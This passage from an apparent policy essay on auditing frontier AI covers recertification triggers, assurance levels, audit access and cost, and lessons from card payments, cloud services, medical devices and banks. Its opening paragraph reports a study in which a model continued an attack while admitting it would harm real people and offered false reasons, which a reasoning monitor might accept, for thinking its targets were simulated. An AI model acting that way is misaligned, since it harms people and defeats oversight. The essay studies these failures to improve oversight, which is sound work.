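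Automated monitoring is weak against models that reason their way around a rule. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 often continued its attack even in situations where it said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept such reasons. This is why Anthropic's monitor, which checks transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed an earlier incident at the company. Blocking connections to unapproved websites avoids this weakness because the block doesn't depend on what the model believes.

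Under the proposal, a certificate would list the assumptions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If an assumption no longer held, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone reviewed the change. ETSI's method, described earlier, also allows automatic withdrawal, but a failed measurement triggers it. Under this proposal, a certificate could lapse before any measurement failed, for example because the vendor replaced a filter.

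It is hard to decide which changes should trigger recertification, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this, for example on how large a change in capability has to be. AI auditors lack the established thresholds that financial auditors use to decide which errors matter. Requiring recertification for every new filter would penalise frequent updates, as deVadoss's expiring claims do, but requiring it only for new models would let a vendor give an existing model powerful new tools without a review. Until auditors agree on a general rule, each certificate could at least list the changes that would trigger recertification, so that the developer can't argue afterwards that a change was minor.

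### Four levels of assurance

Audits also differ in depth. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and give cost estimates that they call highly uncertain. The dates below are their forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What it can still miss | Cost in dollars | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal information | Undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice | 300,000 to 600,000 | Now |
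| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal records, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | 1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and decisions | Very sophisticated deception | Several million a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million a year | Possibly late 2027 |

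They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Even AAL-2 assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving its auditors.

METR's work at Anthropic doesn't clearly fit one level. It lasted 11 weeks and included interviews and extensive internal data, as AAL-2 requires. But METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models and didn't test them, although even AAL-1 includes testing. Records and interviews may have been the better evidence for judging the speed of research, but they would not be enough to judge whether a model resists misuse. Readers therefore can't learn much from a level unless they also know which question the auditors were trying to answer.

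### Access, secrecy, cost and capacity

Outside assessment of frontier models depends heavily on the developer's voluntary cooperation. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. In METR's assessment of research speed, Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. This would penalize refusal only if customers or regulators paid attention to the auditors' verdict.

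Access is of limited use to the public if the evidence stays secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. There is a safety reason for this as well as a commercial one, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk METR was assessing. But readers then have to rely on METR's judgement.

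The terms of external review have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR controlled its conclusions and could state whether redactions had affected them. A further step would be to give the full report to a regulator, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for some cases. The regulator could then check whether the redacted evidence supports the published conclusion without revealing that evidence to competitors.

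Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. An AAL-1 audit every three months would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million a year, less than half a percent of the revenue threshold for SB 53's strictest duties. However, each audit covers one system, and developers maintain many, including research models, previews and versions for particular customers. Auditing ten systems this often would cost $12 million to $24 million a year. A small developer could hardly afford that, and a large one would have a reason to define its systems as broadly as possible to reduce the number of audits.

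A shortage of auditors may be harder to solve than a lack of funding. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits, but not until 2030, to give what a California Assembly analysis called a "nascent industry" time to grow. The final law requires developers only to disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

Suppose five developers each release a model every two months, and each audit occupies ten specialists for three months. The 30 audits a year would need 75 specialists working full-time, and every audit would end after the developer's next model came out. Reusing the scheduled governance review would save some of this work, since the auditors wouldn't have to examine each developer's release procedure six times a year.

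More auditors would also mean more places where powerful models run without their usual filters. The same outside partner built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and AISI is one of the most experienced testers in the world. AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. An accreditation scheme for auditors should therefore examine how they contain a model as well as how they test it.

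## What payment cards, cloud services, medical devices and banks show

The reporting rules for frontier models are too new for anyone to know whether they prevent harm. Card payments, government cloud services, medical devices and the statistical models banks use have longer records of approvals, repeated checks or monitoring. No regulator in these fields has assigned similar organisations to different kinds of assessment and counted the failures, but the records still give some idea of how long a good result lasts and how useful a careful first test is.

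### Payment cards

Companies that handle card data must follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. Version 3.2.1, which expired in March 2024, had 12 main requirements divided into 79 controls, such as installing critical security updates within a month. Assessors validate compliance once a year. Some companies also have an interim assessment several months before validation, and Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) compiles interim results from six assessment firms. Nearly all the organisations had passed a previous validation, so the interim results show how many had kept their controls in place.

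| Year | Organisations with every control in place | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

In seven of the nine years, most of these organisations failed the recheck. A certificate from the previous year was therefore poor evidence that a company still met the whole standard.

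Full compliance is a harsh measure, though. If a company had each of the 79 controls in place 95.5% of the time, and the controls failed independently, it would have all of them in place only 2.6% of the time. The average company was missing fewer controls in 2023 than in 2016, even though full compliance peaked in 2016. The samples are also small. Judging from the percentages, about 11 of 34 organisations passed in 2022 and nine of 63 in 2023. Verizon, which sells security consulting, doesn't claim its sample is representative. It attributes part of the 2023 decline to preparation for a new version of the standard.

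In every year from 2014 to 2023, companies met the requirement for regular security testing less often than any of the other 11 requirements. In 2023, 20% of organisations couldn't show four passing internal scans for weaknesses in the previous 12 months, although the standard calls for one every quarter. A law that required continuous assessment of AI could run into the same problem unless somebody verified that the assessments took place.

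These figures also support fixed reviews. The interim assessments took place because a required validation was coming, and in 2023 about six in seven companies found something to fix before it. Without the deadline, many might not have checked. In Verizon's *2018 Payment Security Report* (2018), 40% of organisations measured their compliance only once a year, for the validation itself, and 19% measured it monthly.

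None of this measures card theft. The best-known claim about breaches, reported in PYMNTS's *Nearly Half Of Global Firms Fail At Payment Security*, is that no breached organisation Verizon investigated was fully compliant when it was breached. This is consistent with compliance protecting companies, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because investigators search harder after a breach and 417 test procedures give them many chances to find a fault. Most companies that hadn't been breached would also have failed the same test in most years.

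A comparison on a single requirement is fairer. In 2017, 66.7% of organisations assessed after a breach met the firewall requirement, compared with 81.1% of those at an interim assessment. The lower rate among breached organisations is expected, but they may also have been weaker in other ways. No published data appear to show whether companies that monitor their controls continuously suffer fewer breaches than those that check once a year.

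Thieves attack card payment systems every day, and in that respect card payments are the closest of the four fields to AI security. But most of the lapses Verizon records come from a company's own neglect, such as failing to update an inventory, rather than from new attacks.

### Cloud services

FedRAMP is the US government programme that reviews the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. Its traditional process relied on long written descriptions of security measures, and so many applications piled up that FedRAMP reassigned nearly all its staff to the backlog. FedRAMP (2025) calls the old review "onerous" and describes a replacement, FedRAMP 20x, built around automation.

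Under FedRAMP 20x, a cloud provider shows that it meets a set of Key Security Indicators, which are short statements about how its service should work. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) is that, wherever reasonable, the provider changes its systems by installing a new, recorded version rather than altering the live one. Software can check this repeatedly. At least every three months, providers must revalidate whatever software can't check.

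The automation still needs human review. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* requires a recognised independent assessor or FedRAMP itself to assess each provider's validation process, and the provider must pass on the result unaltered. Brown recommends a similar periodic review of the monitoring of AI systems, but FedRAMP makes its review compulsory.

The results of FedRAMP 20x so far are mostly counts of approvals. In the first pilot, from April to September 2025, providers submitted 26 complete applications, but FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that the programme finished reviewing only 13 because demand was higher than expected. Automated evidence apparently didn't remove the shortage of reviewers. The second pilot drew 14 qualifying applications, and its first approvals came on 6 March 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). Bright Defense's *FedRAMP 20x Accelerates Continuous Validation*,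 a vendor's blog post, reports six more by 27 April.

The full rules followed on 24 June. Since 21 October, FedRAMP has marked pilot certificates separately in its public list so that agencies can tell them from full ones. This precaution is useful because a provider certified under the trial rules may not have met the final ones.

These numbers don't show that agencies' data are safer. The providers volunteered, and FedRAMP limited the second pilot to providers that had passed the first, AI services it had prioritised, and a few kinds of security and compliance tools. These companies were probably better prepared than the average applicant. At about the same time, FedRAMP's final reviewers stopped trying to eliminate all risk and began to concentrate on giving agencies the information to judge it. If approvals are faster, lighter reviews may be part of the reason.

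The old process also included monthly scans and annual assessments after authorisation, so it wasn't purely a one-time approval. A later study could compare breaches under the two routes, but it would need far more services than the pilots had. If 3% of services on the old route suffered a serious breach each year and the 20x route halved that rate, researchers would need to follow about 1,500 services on each route for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

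The method should carry over well to an AI system's ordinary settings, such as the bank's refund limit, but not to the language model's resistance to new attacks.

### Medical devices

Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices come closer to measuring harm. The FDA clears most such devices through a route called 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but doesn't require a trial on patients. Two studies have examined whether devices with better clinical evidence are less likely to be recalled: *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

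| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43.4% of recalls within 12 months of clearance | Half of recalled devices within 458 days |
| Link with clinical evidence | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without reported validation | 7.8% recalled without a clinical study, 2.6% with one |

The timing of recalls matters when choosing how often to assess a system. In the data from Lee and colleagues, 96.6% of devices had no recall after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. The risk of recall was therefore 3.4% in the first year, about 1.6% a year over the next two and about 0.9% a year after that. If AI systems in general follow this pattern, an assessor with a budget for five reviews should hold several in the first year rather than one each year. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse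 unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data, which would add a second check when many faults come to light.

Most of these faults were probably present from the start. Of 182 recalls, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 a delay or loss of function. Two smaller categories account for all but two of the rest, which leaves at most two recalls for changes made after release. This suggests that the first assessment missed more faults than later changes introduced. However, the study excluded software updates that manufacturers didn't label as recalls, so it would not include a faulty update that a manufacturer quietly repaired.

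How much clinical testing helps is less clear. Ren and colleagues found a threefold raw difference in recall rates between devices with and without clinical studies, but it shrinks once they adjust for other characteristics. For a typical device with no reported problems, their model estimates a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if a clinical study exists and 4.9% if it doesn't, and the ranges around these estimates are wide and overlap. Some of the apparent benefit of clinical studies may reflect the kind of device, since 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware were recalled, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices.

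Lee and colleagues adjusted for whether the manufacturer was publicly traded, which was associated with nearly six times the odds of recall, but they didn't separate software from hardware. Ren and colleagues separated the two but didn't account for public trading. They did adjust for problems reported after release. If poor testing leads to more problems, and the problems lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect they were trying to measure, and the true benefit of a clinical study could be larger than their adjusted estimate.

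"Has a clinical study" is also a loose description. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same 903 devices, found clinical studies for 13 of the recalled devices, but details of the study's design for only four of those.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of injuries, because a careful manufacturer may recall a device before it hurts anyone, while an unmonitored device may do harm for years without being recalled. There is almost no direct evidence on patient outcomes, as the title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* indicates.

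Recall studies are also biased against gates, because they omit dangerous devices that failed FDA review. The best-known example of a successful gate comes from medicines. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States, and the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey withheld approval because the evidence of safety was inadequate. By the end of 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and it harmed thousands of children in countries where it was on sale. Kelsey hadn't predicted the birth defects, but the gate worked because the company had to supply evidence, and the delay kept the drug off the general market until the danger was known.

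Monitoring after release would have been a poor substitute for checks before release, because the injuries were permanent by the time anyone could count them. The same reasoning applies to an AI system whose first failure could be catastrophic, but much less to mistaken refunds, which the bank can measure and repay.

The devices in these studies faced changing patients and careless use, and reported problems with use were among those most strongly associated with recall. But people seldom tried to make the devices fail, so the decline in risk after the first year shouldn't reassure the bank about attacks.

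### Banks

American banks have worked with guidance on the whole life of a model since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued what the Federal Reserve calls SR 11-7. The guidance covered the development, validation and monitoring of models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay, and called for a review of each model at least once a year. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that it led banks to invest heavily in periodic validation and documentation. Regulators and banks came to think examiners were applying the guidance too rigidly, especially at small banks.

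On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and combines a gate with continuing work:

- *Validation* tests whether a model performs as expected and identifies its limits. It generally happens before first use. If an urgent business need doesn't allow this, the bank should consider limits on the model's use or closer monitoring.
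- *Outcomes analysis* compares a model's estimates with what later happened, for example how many borrowers defaulted.
- *Ongoing monitoring* checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

The guidance for banks sets no fixed interval for validating models. The frequency depends on a model's purpose, its method and how often it changes, so a bank could examine a rarely used model every few years and a major lending model every few months. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it means no one can simply check whether a bank has done this year's review. The guidance isn't enforceable either, so supervisors won't criticize a bank just for failing to follow it, although they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models.

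A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". If the example bank operated in the United States, the guidance would cover a conventional statistical model that scores overdraft applicants, but not the language model that talks to them. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, complains that this leaves bankers to resolve many concerns about AI on their own. The exclusion is understandable, since outcomes analysis works best when a model produces a number that somebody can later compare with a result, but it leaves out the systems that change fastest.

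The examiner framework that the OCC published on 4 November partly fills the gap. It ties the strength of controls to the consequences of a failure, so a simple agent that can start payments may need stronger controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By that logic, the refund tool deserves more attention than the language model's fluency. However, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework doesn't set supervisory expectations for banks. It helps examiners decide what to ask, and banks can still choose how often they test.

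No published study appears to have measured whether annual reviews prevent losses, even though SR 11-7 was in effect for fifteen years. The agencies justify the revision by their experience as supervisors, feedback from the industry and advances in modelling, and the new guidance contains no figures on model failures. A simple comparison of losses before and after 2011 wouldn't help much, because banks also faced new capital rules and stress tests in those years. Nobody can yet tell whether the more flexible approach of 2026 is better or worse.

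Bank supervisors are unusually well placed to study whether testing AI systems more often reduces losses. They examine many banks, can see confidential loss records and could note how often each bank tests a given type of AI system. Banks with riskier systems may test more often, so a fair study would have to compare similar uses, such as customer-service agents with the same refund limit. It would also have to record attacks separately from ordinary errors.
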